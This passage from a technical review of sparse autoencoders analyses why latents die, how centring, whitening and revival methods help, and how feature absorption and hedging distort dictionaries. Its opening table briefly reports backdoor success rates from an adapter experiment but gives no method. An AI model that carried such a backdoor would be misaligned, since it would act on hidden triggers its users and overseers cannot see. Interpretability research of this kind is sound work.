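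With the hard mask, only selected latents get a gradient, as in a TopK SAE. The soft gate uses a softmax, so every latent gets a positive weight that grows with its activation. The boundary surrogate concentrates the gradient on latents close to the cutoff between the eighth and ninth largest. Masiak and colleagues trained each version twice on a single layer with 448 latents in total, changing only the random seed.

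| Backward pass | Latents never selected | Loss on clean examples | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mask | 5 and 2 | 1.1510 and 1.1483 | 95.0% and 99.7% |
| Soft gate | 7 and 4 | 1.1490 and 1.1493 | 96.6% and 99.2% |
| Boundary surrogate | 1 and 1 | 1.1484 and 1.1495 | 94.2% and 99.2% |

Masiak and colleagues chose the soft gate to prevent dead latents, but it left slightly more latents unused than the hard mask did, and the boundary surrogate left the fewest. With two runs each and at most seven unused latents, these differences could easily be due to chance. The loss differed more between the two hard-mask runs than between any two versions with the same seed, so there is no sign that the choice of version affected performance.

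The soft gate also gives a gradient to fewer latents than Masiak and colleagues claim. They write that all latents can receive one, but they apply the gate after a ReLU. A latent with a negative pre-activation still gets no gradient because the ReLU's slope there is zero, so the gate helps only latents that are positive but not among the top eight.

The result probably transfers poorly to SAEs. One in eight of the adapter's latents is active on each token, compared with one in 1,024 in the TopK example above, so masking is much less likely to do harm in the adapter. The adapter is also trained on the model's prediction loss, not on reconstructing an activation vector. Surrogates could still matter in a wide SAE, where far more latents receive no gradient.

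### A penalty with nothing to oppose it

In an ordinary L1 SAE, the ReLU blocks both the penalty gradient and the reconstruction gradient when a latent is off. A penalty added to a TopK SAE can still act on a latent that TopK has turned off, even though that latent gets no reconstruction gradient. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) adds penalties of this kind to make latents respond to more specific content. One is the sum of the positive activations that TopK discards. Another is the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm of all the activations before selection, which is lower when a few latents account for most of the activity.

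The activations that TopK discards receive no reconstruction gradient. A penalty on their sum pushes an unselected latent down by the same amount whether the residual points along its column or directly away from it. If TopK selects the latent on other inputs, the reconstruction gradient from those inputs can counteract the penalty, but otherwise the penalty drives the latent's activations to zero.

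Jacquier and colleagues therefore penalised only latents that TopK had selected at least once in the current batch of 2,048 images. To test whether this restriction was necessary, they trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on the outputs of three vision models, using two image collections and three values of k. They ran each setting once with the restriction and once without. These are some of the results for the penalty on discarded activations, using Open Images.

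| Vision model | k | Dead latents with the restriction | Dead latents without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32 | 40 | 2,514 |
| CLIP | 128 | 0 | 423 |
| SigLIP2 | 32 | 182 | 1,438 |
| Supervised ViT | 32 | 12 | 2,426 |
| Supervised ViT | 128 | 0 | 12 |

Across both penalties and all settings, removing the restriction increased the number of dead latents in 32 of 36 comparisons. In the other four, all with the supervised ViT on ImageNet, there were no dead latents either way. Each setting used only one random seed, but an increase from 40 to 2,514 is too large to dismiss as noise. All the runs included AuxK, which was too weak at the settings used to reverse the increase.

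Penalising only the discarded activations made the latents more specific without a noticeable loss of reconstruction accuracy. Jacquier and colleagues scored each latent by the similarity among the images that activate it. For CLIP on ImageNet at k = 32, the average score rose from 0.498 to 0.526, while the explained variance fell from 77.5% to 77.4%. They chose the penalty's strength to maximise this score on validation data, which favours the method somewhat, although they measured the gain on separate test images. When they penalised the selected activations as well, reconstruction worsened much faster as the penalty grew, because the penalty also shrank the activations used for reconstruction.

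## Why do some latents never fire, and what revives them?

Dead latents, which stay off on every input, waste part of the dictionary. If 70% of a dictionary's 32,000 latents are dead, it can represent at most 9,600 features. The share of dead latents varies widely between networks. Simon, Adams and Zou trained SAEs with identical settings on several networks (*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). Almost no latents were dead for GPT-2, but 72% were for AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules.

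Latents die for at least three reasons. Some start where no input can turn them on. Others start out active, but a large λ or a high learning rate pushes their pre-activations below zero on every input during training. And some may never learn a feature because it is too rare in the training data.

### When does a latent count as dead?

Researchers can't test every possible input, so they count a latent as dead if it stays off for a set number of inputs. Simon and colleagues use 100,000 held-out activation vectors, Gao and colleagues use 10 million tokens during training, and Chaudhry and colleagues use 10,000 training steps, which is 41 million tokens in their largest experiment.

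If a latent fires on each token independently with probability p, the chance that it stays off for N tokens is about e^(−pN).

| How often the latent fires | Off for 100,000 tokens | Off for 10 million | Off for 41 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1 million tokens | 90% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Once in 10 million | 99% | 37% | 2% |
| Once in 100 million | 99.9% | 90% | 66% |

(Real features come in clusters, because a rare topic can fill a whole document, so long silences are more common than the table suggests.)

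The window matters most for wide dictionaries. Simon and colleagues found that the number of dead latents levels off by about 100,000 examples. Most of their experiments used 8,192 latents with 64 active at a time, so the average latent fired once in 128 tokens. With two million latents and 32 active, the average latent fires once in about 65,000 tokens. A working latent with exactly that rate has roughly a one-in-five chance of staying off for 100,000 tokens.

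### Dead before training starts

In some layers, a few entries of the activation vector are large and nearly constant across tokens. Suppose one entry is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. If an encoder row of length one has a weight of 0.01 on the large entry, that entry adds about 10 to the latent's pre-activation on every token. If the weight is −0.01, it subtracts about 10. The other entries together contribute only about ±1, so the latent with the positive weight fires on every token and the latent with the negative weight never fires.

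Simon and colleagues turn this into a general formula. Let μ be the mean activation vector and σ the list of standard deviations of its entries. With all biases at zero, the pre-activation of latent i splits into two parts:

zᵢ = eᵢ · μ + eᵢ · (x − μ)

The first part is a shift that is the same for every input, and the second is a signal that depends on the input. If the encoder rows are random vectors of length one in d dimensions, the shifts are roughly normally distributed across latents, with standard deviation ‖μ‖/√d. A latent's signal is roughly normal across inputs, with standard deviation ‖σ‖/√d. The ratio of the two is

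γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖

(This γ is unrelated to the measure of shrinkage with the same symbol.)

In a sample of N inputs, the largest signal is about C standard deviations above zero, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t. For N = 100,000, C is 4.26. A latent never fires if its shift is below −C‖σ‖/√d, because even the largest signal can't lift it above zero. Dividing this limit by the standard deviation of the shifts gives −C/γ, so

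share of latents never above zero = Φ(−C/γ)

The number of dimensions cancels out, which allows comparisons between networks of different widths.

In a TopK SAE, a latent must also rank among the k largest. When γ is large, nearly the same k latents have the largest pre-activations on every input, namely those whose rows point most closely along μ. The cutoff is then t_k standard deviations above the average shift, where t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n) for n latents, and

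share of latents never selected ≈ Φ(t_k − C/γ)

This share includes the latents that never rise above zero. For k = 64 and n = 8,192, t_k is 2.42. At γ = 15, C/γ is 0.284, so the formulas give Φ(−0.284) = 39% and Φ(2.136) = 98.4%.

| γ | Never above zero | Never among the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98.4% |
| Very large | 50% | 99.2% |

AlphaFold3 and the ninth layer of ESM3, a protein language model, both have a γ of about 15. In both, about 98% of a TopK SAE's latents were dead before training.

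The size of the test window has little effect on this kind of death. Increasing it from 10,000 to a million inputs raises C only from 3.72 to 4.75, which lowers the predicted share below zero at γ = 15 from 40% to 38%. A longer window would therefore reclassify many latents that rarely fire as alive, but few of those that the offset keeps off.

Simon and colleagues tested the prediction on 454 combinations of model and layer, from language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between γ and the share of dead latents at initialisation was 0.82 for latents never above zero and 0.89 for latents never selected. Layers with a higher γ therefore tend to have more dead latents, but these correlations don't show whether the formula gives the right percentage. In some layers of ESM3, the formula predicts too many latents stuck below zero because the signals have heavier tails than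 a normal distribution. In layer 29, the largest of 100,000 signals was typically eight standard deviations above zero, compared with 4.3 for a normal distribution, which is enough to turn on latents that the formula counts as dead.

Measuring γ correctly also requires rescaling every token's activation vector to a common length, because differences in length inflate σ and hide the offset. Rescaling doesn't change which latents rank highest on a token. In DINOv3-7B, a vision model, γ measured without rescaling had a correlation of −0.61 with latent death across layers, although the true relationship is positive.

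### Why training is slow to repair a bad start

The encoder subtracts the bias b from its input, so the offset would disappear if training made b equal to μ. Simon and colleagues used artificial data whose γ they could set to study how this happens.

At γ = 20, latents that were above zero but never selected recovered within about 200,000 training steps. The latents aligned with μ first grew stronger until they reconstructed it. Their activations then fell, which lowered the cutoff for selection and allowed other latents to be selected. Recovery was almost as fast with b frozen.

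Latents stuck below zero get no gradient on their own weights, so only a change in b could raise them. They recovered as b moved towards μ and never recovered when b was frozen.

The bias b learns slowly for two reasons. First, the gradient of an encoder row includes the input x as a factor, so a large μ makes that gradient large, while the bias gradient has no such factor. The active latents therefore learn to reconstruct μ long before b does. Second, once they have, little of μ is left in the residual, which determines b's gradient. At γ = 20, b reached about 99% of μ within 120,000 steps when trained alone, but only 87% after a million steps of normal training. At γ of 30 or more, 75–90% of latents were still dead after two million steps.

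The recovery of some latents also kills others. As activations fall for the latents aligned with μ, some drop below zero and stay there. At γ = 20, these new deaths offset half of the recoveries, and at γ = 30 they offset nearly all of them. The number of dead latents can therefore look flat while many latents are dying and recovering.

A large ‖μ‖ slows recovery even when γ is the same. AlphaFold3's mean vector has a length of about 80,000, compared with 500 for layer 9 of ESM3. After the same amount of training, 98% of the latents in AlphaFold3's SAE were still dead, while 83% were dead in ESM3's.

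### Centring and whitening

Setting b to the centre of the data before training removes the shift eᵢ · μ, so every latent starts with a pre-activation that varies around zero. On AlphaFold3, this reduced the share of dead latents at initialisation from 98% to under 5%. On layer 24 of ESM3, an ordinary TopK SAE ended training with about 75% of its latents dead, while a centred one had almost none.

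Centring also made the dictionary more useful. Simon and colleagues tested SAEs on 187 known biological concepts in ESM3, counting a concept as captured if at least one latent identified it well. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 latents captured 73.

The choice of centre affects how many latents are dead, because a few tokens with very long activation vectors can pull the arithmetic mean away from the typical token. In one layer of the vision model DINOv3-B, 58% of latents were dead at initialisation without centring, 92% with the arithmetic mean and none with the geometric median. Bricken and colleagues initialised b at the geometric median in 2023, but Simon and colleagues note that later researchers have used centring inconsistently and with little explanation of when it is needed.

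Centring isn't enough to prevent dead latents if the data vary mostly along a few directions. In Evo1, a genomic model, four of the 4,096 principal components (perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them) account for 99% of the variance. The few latents that point along these directions have the largest pre-activations on nearly every input. Centring reduced the share of latents dead at initialisation from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training.

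Whitening removes this imbalance. It subtracts the mean, rotates the data so that each principal component has its own axis, and divides the values along each axis by their standard deviation. The data then varies equally in every direction. Simon and colleagues found no dead latents at initialisation in any model they whitened. They recommend whitening when the effective rank, roughly the number of directions that share the variance, is below about 2% of the number of dimensions.

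Whitening also changes the reconstruction task. Suppose the data have a standard deviation of 30 in one direction and 1 in another. Missing the first direction entirely adds 900 to the average squared error before whitening and 1 afterwards, the same as missing the second. The SAE must then reconstruct minor directions as accurately as major ones, although the major ones may contain more of the structure researchers want to find. Partial whitening is a compromise. On Evo1, no latents were dead when the researchers raised each component's variance to the power 0.4 instead of making all the variances equal.

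### Latents that die during training

A latent that starts well can still die if λ is large. In the gradient formula from the previous section, an active latent's pre-activation rises only on inputs where dᵢ · r exceeds λ/2. Suppose the residual has length 10 in 512 dimensions. For a random unit-length decoder column, dᵢ · r is then typically about ±0.44. At λ = 0.2, about 41% of firings raise the pre-activation. At λ = 2, only about 1% do, so the pre-activation is likely to fall below zero before the column has learned anything useful.

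A strong L1 penalty can kill latents during training. Simon and colleagues trained a centred L1 SAE on Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator. Centring meant that no latents started out dead because of an offset, but at the largest of four values of the L1 coefficient λ, about 80% died during training. Raising λ gradually gives latents time to become useful. Gao and colleagues increased it over the first 5% of training for their L1 SAEs on GPT-4, and few latents died.

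Gao and colleagues also reduce the number of dead latents by initializing each encoder row parallel to its decoder column. Early in training the residual resembles the input, so when a latent initialized this way fires, dᵢ · r is likely to be positive and firing reduces the error. If the two directions were independent, firing would be as likely to increase the error as to reduce it. In a TopK SAE with two million latents on GPT-2 small, up to 90% of latents died with neither this initialization nor an auxiliary loss, and either one greatly reduced the number.

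A high learning rate can push a latent below zero in a single step, and the latent may not recover. Simon and colleagues report inconsistent evidence for this. They write that on artificial data the learning rate alone raised the share of dead latents from near zero to over 90%, with or without centring. But they report in the caption of the graph they cite that centring kept the share below 6% at every learning rate they tried.

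They also describe a fault in the Adam optimiser that other researchers had identified. Adam divides a running average of a weight's gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. With the usual settings, the average of the squares changes much more slowly. If a latent has been off long enough for both averages to fade to nearly zero, its next gradient g changes them to about 0.1g and 0.001g². The resulting step is about 3.2 times the normal size (0.1/√0.001), which can turn the latent off again. A variant called SparseAdam updates the averages only for latents with nonzero gradients, which considerably reduced such deaths in earlier work.

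Rare features are the hardest case to diagnose. A feature that appears once in 10 million tokens appears about 40 times in a training run of 400 million tokens, which may be too few for a latent to learn it. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the dead latents in their largest dictionaries, but they did not test this by varying the amount of data.

### Three ways to revive a latent

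The missed firing in the previous section can illustrate what the main revival methods do. The input and target are (2, 2), the residual is (0.2, 2), and latent 2 has a pre-activation of −0.3, so it gets no gradient. Suppose latent 2 is also off on every other input.

Resampling moves a dead latent to a position where it fires. Bricken and colleagues periodically looked for latents that had not fired for many steps and reset their encoder weights to match data points that the SAE reconstructed badly. If the new encoder row is (0.25, 0.25), latent 2 has an activation of 1 on this input and the residual becomes (0.2, 1). At λ = 0.4 the ordinary gradient for the row is (0.4 − 2) × (2, 2) = (−3.2, −3.2), so gradient descent increases the latent's activation on this input. Resampling doesn't alter the loss or its gradient, but it does nothing for a dead latent between resets. It is also unlikely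 to work well on data with a large offset, because every data point then lies close to the direction of μ and a latent reset to match one of them would fire on nearly everything.

Ghost gradients give dead latents an artificial gradient at every step. The method computes an extra reconstruction from the dead latents alone and trains them to match the residual. It uses the exponential of their pre-activations, which is positive even when the pre-activation is negative. Latent 2 would contribute e^(−0.3) = 0.74 units of its column. Ignoring scaling factors, the gradient for its encoder row is −2 × (2 − 0.74) × 0.74 × (2, 2), or about (−3.7, −3.7). But at a pre-activation of −10, as in the example with the constant entry, the exponential is 0.00005 and the gradient is almost zero. Simon and colleagues suspect that this is why ghost gradients reduced some deaths caused by training but not those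 caused by an offset.

AuxK also trains dead latents to match the residual, but without the exponential. At each step, Gao and colleagues use only the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512, and add the squared error of these latents' reconstruction of the residual to the main loss with a weight of about 1/32. This increases training compute by about 10%. In their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, only 7% were dead.

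AuxK applies a ReLU to the dead latents, so latent 2 still gets no gradient at a pre-activation of −0.3. If its pre-activation were 0.1 but other latents always outranked it, AuxK would give its encoder row a gradient of −2 × 1.9 × (2, 2)/32, or about (−0.24, −0.24). AuxK therefore revives latents that have positive pre-activations but are never selected, and can't directly help those whose pre-activations stay negative.

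AuxK nevertheless reduced the number of latents below zero in Simon and colleagues' experiments. It did this by keeping latents from falling below zero when the cutoff for selection dropped, not by making b learn faster. This worked at moderate offsets, with γ between about 10 and 20. At γ of 30 or more, most of the latents below zero had started there, and AuxK made little difference. On layer 24 of ESM3, it left about 25% of latents dead, compared with almost none after centring.

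AuxK can also act on healthy latents. If a latent counts as dead after 10 million tokens without firing, one that fires on average once per 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of counting as dead at any given moment. AuxK may then train it to reconstruct the current reconstruction error, which can pull it away from its rare feature.

### Overlapping columns and the adaptive elastic net

Chaudhry and colleagues attribute dead latents to the abrupt jumps that overlapping columns cause in the best L1 code. A one-layer encoder can follow these jumps only with very large weights, and they argue that training instead pushes the affected latents below zero, where they stay.

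Their remedy is the adaptive elastic net SAE, which uses ReLU latents and two penalties. They put a factor of ½ on the squared error, so in the notation used here their loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + 2λ₁ Σᵢ wᵢfᵢ + 2λ₂ Σᵢ fᵢ²

Each latent has its own weight wᵢ, which changes during training, and λ₂ is the same for all latents. The squared term favours sharing activity between similar latents. If two columns are identical, the codes (4, 0) and (2, 2) give the same reconstruction and the same L1 norm, but their sums of squares are 16 and 8. The squared penalty is therefore lower for (2, 2), which keeps both latents in use.

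With this term and fixed weights, the best code changes by at most 1/(2√(2λ₂)) times the change in the input. At the λ₂ of 0.0001 that Chaudhry and colleagues used on Llama 3.1 8B, this factor is about 35, so the bound is weak in practice. It also applies to the best code, not the one the trained encoder produces.

The weights are harder to justify. The formula is

wᵢ = (h_ref/(h̄ᵢ + 0.00001))^½, kept between 0.01 and 10

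where h̄ᵢ is a running average of latent i's activation and h_ref is the mean of h̄ over the most active 5% of latents. (The exponent can vary, and ½ is the value for Llama.) A latent with the reference average has a weight of 1, and one with a hundredth of it has a weight of 10. The formula therefore penalises quiet latents most, which should make death more likely. In their explanation of why the method works, however, Chaudhry and colleagues write that frequently active latents receive the larger penalty, which lets underused latents become active. This contradicts their formula. Their proof that the method selects the right latents follows the formula, and requires the penalty on permanently inactive latents to grow without limit.

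Elsewhere they acknowledge that the weights could eliminate a latent that starts slowly, so they keep all weights at 1 for the first 4,000 steps. Any reduction in dead latents more plausibly comes from the squared term, this delay, or using ReLU instead of TopK.

They compared their SAE with a TopK SAE that had no auxiliary loss and no resampling. The dictionaries had 4,096 latents for Pythia-70M and 131,072 for Llama 3.1 8B. The Pythia figures are averages over three training runs.

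| Model | Active latents, TopK / elastic net | Dead, TopK / elastic net | Explained variance, TopK / elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 16 / 18.2 | 2.3% / 6.6% | 0.680 / 0.632 |
| Pythia-70M | 32 / 33.9 | 13.9% / 1.3% | 0.760 / 0.719 |
| Pythia-70M | 128 / 127.5 | 12.0% / 3.1% | 0.904 / 0.854 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 / 34.5 | 88.0% / 55.4% | 0.505 / 0.199 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 / 68.8 | 80.2% / 45.0% | 0.580 / 0.400 |
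| Llama 3.1 8B | 127.8 / 125.8 | 80.3% / 39.3% | 0.656 / 0.469 |

The elastic net SAE had fewer dead latents than the TopK SAE in every case but the first, and it always explained less variance. In the fourth row, it had about 58,000 live latents compared with 16,000 for TopK, but explained less than half as much variance. Chaudhry and colleagues present this as a trade-off between accuracy and use of the dictionary. They did not test whether people could interpret the additional live latents, so it isn't clear what benefit came with the lower accuracy.

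Shrinkage remains as well, although they write that the adaptive weights eliminate it. They measure it by dividing the L1 norm of the reconstructions by that of the original vectors. With about 128 active latents on Pythia-70M, the ratio was 0.876 for the elastic net SAE and 0.954 for TopK. (A missing feature also lowers this ratio, so not all of the difference has to be shrinkage.)

### Is it the overlap or the offset?

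The clearest evidence for the overlap theory comes from artificial data with 1,024 true directions in 256 dimensions. Chaudhry and colleagues made the directions overlap by mixing a shared vector into all of them. Few latents died without the shared vector. When the typical cosine between directions was 0.9 and 16 latents were active, 97.7% of the TopK SAE's latents died, compared with 40.9% for the elastic net.

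But the shared vector also moves the whole data cloud away from zero, since every active feature adds to it with a positive strength. With their settings, γ rises from about 0.1 to about 9. For the window they used, Simon and colleagues' formulas then predict that 95% of latents in a TopK SAE and 29% in a ReLU SAE are dead before training. These figures are close enough to the results that the offset could explain most of the difference. Measuring the effect of overlap alone would require repeating the experiment with centred data.

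The two studies also seem to disagree about language models. Simon and colleagues report training SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried, whereas about 80% of latents died in the TopK SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B. Their results are similar on Pythia-70M, which both examined. Simon and colleagues report that 3.6% of latents were dead at initialisation in layer 2, and the trained TopK SAEs in the table had 2–14% dead in layer 3.

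Llama 3.1 8B was not among Simon and colleagues' models, and the Llama SAEs differed from theirs in several other ways. They were 16 times as wide, with 32 of 131,072 latents active, so each latent is selected on one token in 4,096 on average, compared with one in 128 in the narrower SAEs. An offset does more damage in such a dictionary, where the formula predicts 98% dead latents at γ = 3 instead of 84%. Chaudhry and colleagues also started b at zero, and their encoder, as written, doesn't subtract b. With that encoder, a latent below zero on every input would have no way to recover.

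Too little data is unlikely to be the main cause. The Llama SAEs trained on about 3,100 tokens per latent. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens, or about 2,500 per latent, and only 7% of its latents were dead, even under a stricter standard that counts a latent as dead if it doesn't fire for 10 million tokens. Their SAE used a centred bias, encoder and decoder directions that started out parallel, and AuxK.

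The learning rate may have contributed. Gao and colleagues found that the largest usable rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of latents. The Llama dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the Pythia one, so by that rule its rate should have been almost six times lower, but Chaudhry and colleagues only halved it.

A small offset doesn't guarantee that a wide dictionary's latents will stay alive either. Up to 90% of latents died in the two-million-latent SAE on GPT-2 small, even though its bias started at the geometric median, so an offset can't have been the main cause. Neither study trained a centred SAE on Llama 3.1 8B or reported its γ, so we don't know how much of the 80% was due to the offset.

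## Does the best-scoring dictionary contain the right features?

The dictionary with the lowest loss can contain the wrong features, even when true features exist and the dictionary has room for all of them. This can happen even if training avoids all the faults described so far, so that no latent is dead, every activation has its full size, and the encoder finds the best code for every input.

### One feature that implies another

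Let p be the direction of a general feature, such as "begins with S", and let c be the direction of a more specific one, such as "is the word *short*". Suppose p and c are orthogonal unit vectors, and each feature has strength 1 when present. Since every input with the specific feature also has the general one, the activation vector is either p or p + c. Two different dictionaries reconstruct both vectors exactly.

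| Dictionary | Code for p | Code for p + c | Active latents on p + c | L1 norm on p + c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p and c | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| p and (p + c)/√2 | (1, 0) | (0, √2) | 1 | 1.41 |

In the second dictionary, the latent for *short* also supplies the parent's direction, and the parent latent stays off although its feature is present. This is called absorption, and a one-pass encoder can easily produce it. If the parent latent's encoder direction is p − c, its pre-activation is 1 on p and 0 on p + c.

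In this example, the wrong dictionary has the lower count of active latents, so a penalty closer to a true count would not fix the problem, as it might have in the earlier example where L1 chose the wrong code. Tuning λ doesn't help either, because the wrong dictionary also has the lower L1 loss at every λ small enough for the latents to fire.

In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues proved that the loss falls steadily on the way from the first dictionary to the second. They add a share δ of the parent's direction to the child's column, which becomes c + δp, and change the parent's encoder direction to p − δc. The reconstruction stays exact for every δ from 0 to 1, while the parent's activation on p + c falls to 1 − δ. Their proof doesn't correct for the growing length of the child's column, so the total activity falls from 2 to 1. With the shared formula's weighting,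 it is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls throughout, but only from 2 to 1.41.

An SAE with four latents, trained on four independent artificial features, recovered all four. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child but still learned the two unrelated features correctly.

Absorption was only partial when the parent's strength varied. On inputs with both features, the child's latent stayed at about 1.27, while the parent's latent fired at 0.22 when the parent had strength 1, at 0.12 when it had strength 0.9, and not at all at 0.75. These numbers match a δ of 0.78. Full absorption would add a fixed amount of p to the reconstruction of every such input, and the parent latent can add more p but can't subtract any. Absorption was weaker still when the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, and the parent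 latent then fired at 0.67 on inputs with both features.

The activation vectors alone can't show that the second dictionary is wrong. If all the strengths are fixed, two mutually exclusive features with directions p and (p + c)/√2 would produce the same directions in the data, so either pair could be the one the network uses. A reader who knows what the second column contains could also work out that the parent is present. The problem arises when someone looks at the texts that activate the first latent, labels it "begins with S", and then relies on it to detect every such word.

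### First letters in Gemma 2

Chanin and colleagues looked for this in Gemma 2 2B using Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's large set of SAEs for that model. They chose first letters because the right answer is known for every word. They used linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on labelled activation vectors, as a benchmark. For each letter, they compared the probe with the SAE latent whose encoder direction was most similar to it, and found that no SAE matched the probes.

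In one SAE at layer 3, latent 6510 seems to represent "begins with S". It has an F1 score of 0.81 and fires on most words that begin with S, but not on *short*. Latent 1085, which fires on variants of *short*, is active instead. Its decoder column has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's "begins with S" direction, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510, but it fires about five times as strongly. The two latents therefore contribute similar amounts of that direction.

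To check that the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues set latents to zero one at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter fell. On *short*, zeroing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect, but the effect almost disappeared after they removed the probe's direction from the latent's column. The model was therefore using the part of the latent unrelated to the word's meaning.

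Their measure of absorption counts words that the probe classifies correctly even though all the main latents for the letter stay off. A word counts only if one other latent has a much larger effect than the rest and its column points at least slightly in the probe's direction. The measure misses cases where the parent latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed direction, so it probably underestimates absorption. It also stops working after layer 17, by which point the model has moved the letter information to another token. Even so, they found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some L1 and TopK SAEs they trained on two other models. Wider and sparser SAEs had more absorption.

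### Splitting and composition

Chanin and colleagues treat absorption as a harmful form of feature splitting. Feature splitting occurs when one latent in a small dictionary becomes several more specific latents in a larger one. For example, in a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 0, one latent fires on words with a lowercase l and another on words with a capital L. A classifier that uses both detects the letter much better than one that uses either alone.

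Splitting a feature lowers the loss whenever the feature has variants that never occur together and the dictionary has a spare latent. Suppose the two variants are (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3). A single latent along (1, 0) leaves a squared error of 0.09 on each. Two latents, one for each variant, remove this error and raise the activity only from 1 to 1.044, because only one fires at a time. The split dictionary has the lower loss at every λ at which the latents fire. Splitting need not mislead a reader, who can recognise both variants and may want the distinction, but it makes the number of features a dictionary finds depend on its width.

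An SAE may also learn a latent for a combination of unrelated features, such as "red triangle". *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) takes this example from earlier work by Demian Till. Suppose every input has one of two colours and one of two shapes, the four feature directions are at right angles, and every active feature has strength 1. An SAE with one latent per feature has two active latents on each input and an L1 norm of 2, while an SAE with one latent per colour-shape pair has one active latent and an L1 norm of 1.41. Both reconstruct the input exactly. Composition can therefore happen without a hierarchy, since neither feature implies the other.

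Two conditions make composition less likely. Representing five colours and three shapes separately takes eight latents, while representing every pair takes 15, so a narrow dictionary may not have room for the pairs. And if the strengths of colour and shape vary independently, a latent with a fixed mixture of the two can't reconstruct both accurately.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

When a dictionary is too narrow to have a latent for some feature, the latents for related features can take on a little of it, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call hedging. They attribute hedging to the reconstruction error, whereas absorption comes from the sparsity penalty.

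If a dictionary for the same p and c has only one latent, whose encoder and decoder directions are the same unit vector, tilting that vector by an angle θ from p towards c gives a squared error of sin²θ on p and 1 − sin 2θ on p + c. For a small tilt, the first error rises by about θ² and the second falls by about 2θ, so some tilt always lowers the average error. If a fraction q of inputs contain p alone and a fraction s contain both p and c, the average error is lowest when tan 2θ = 2s/q.

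| Parent alone | Parent with child | Best tilt | Error with no tilt | Error at the best tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 13° | 0.050 | 0.038 |
| 30% | 10% | 17° | 0.100 | 0.070 |
| 10% | 30% | 40° | 0.300 | 0.046 |

The first row matches an experiment in which Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with one latent on data with these frequencies. The latent's cosine with the child was about a quarter of its cosine with the parent, and the formula gives 0.24. They also plotted the loss for the other two rows and found that an L1 penalty of 0.1 did not move the minimum. (In the second row, the penalty in fact tilts the latent slightly further towards the child, but by less than a fifth of a degree.)

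Hedging can occur even when neither feature implies the other. A decoder column trained on squared error learns the average of whatever the other terms leave unexplained when its latent fires. If a missing feature is more common than usual when the latent fires, the column will include part of that feature. Statisticians call the same effect in regression omitted-variable bias.

The rest of the single-latent experiments fit this explanation. In all of them, the first feature was present on 25% of inputs.

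- When a second, independent feature was present on 20% of inputs, the latent learned the first feature cleanly. The decoder bias b picked up the second at a strength of 0.2, its average value.
- When the second feature was present on 20% of inputs with the first and 10% of those without it, the latent mixed in some of the second at λ = 0.001 but not at λ = 0.1. The mixed latent also fires on inputs that contain only the second feature, and the larger penalty makes this too costly.
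- When these two percentages were reversed, the latent learned a negative amount of the second feature. A larger λ didn't help, because the negative part doesn't make the latent fire more often.

With a second latent, the SAE learned both features correctly in the last two cases, even though the features were still correlated. In the parent-and-child case, a second latent replaces hedging with absorption.

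### Measuring hedging in real dictionaries

In a language model, nobody knows which features a dictionary lacks. Chanin and colleagues therefore add 64 latents to a trained SAE, continue training, and check whether the original decoder columns change along the directions of the new ones. If a column contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, it should lose that part. As a control, they train the original SAE on the same tokens without the new latents. To calculate the hedging degree, they take the difference between the original latents' columns after the two training runs and measure its average length along the 64 new directions. They then subtract its average length along 64 random directions.

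Among Gemma 2 2B SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents, the hedging degree was much higher at 4,096 latents and below. It fell as the SAEs became wider but never reached zero. BatchTopK SAEs had more hedging than L1 SAEs, possibly because the L1 penalty reduces hedging between positively correlated features, as it did in the toy experiment.

In a case study, a single latent was added to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent fired on the code that loads style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of its direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such code.

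The rise in narrow dictionaries is convincing, but the small values in wide ones are harder to interpret. Decoder columns and their changes during training both tend to lie along the directions in which the data vary most, so two unrelated changes could overlap more than random directions would. This makes random directions a lenient baseline. The measure also uses lengths, so it doesn't distinguish a column that lost part of the new direction from one that gained some.

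Width therefore can't solve both problems. A wider dictionary hedges less but absorbs more.

### The wrong number of active latents

The same mixing can occur in a wide enough dictionary if the researcher allows too few active latents. Suppose each of two features has its own latent, but TopK keeps only one latent per input. When both features are present, a single column has to represent both. If the first feature occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with the second on 10%, and TopK keeps the first feature's latent on the shared inputs, the calculation is the same as in the second row of the table. The correct column has an average error of 0.1, while a column tilted 17° toward the second feature has an average error of 0.07.

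The wrong dictionary therefore reconstructs better than the right one at k = 1, although the right one has no error at k = 2. Researchers usually compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a fixed L0, and this comparison can favour the wrong dictionary if that L0 is too low.

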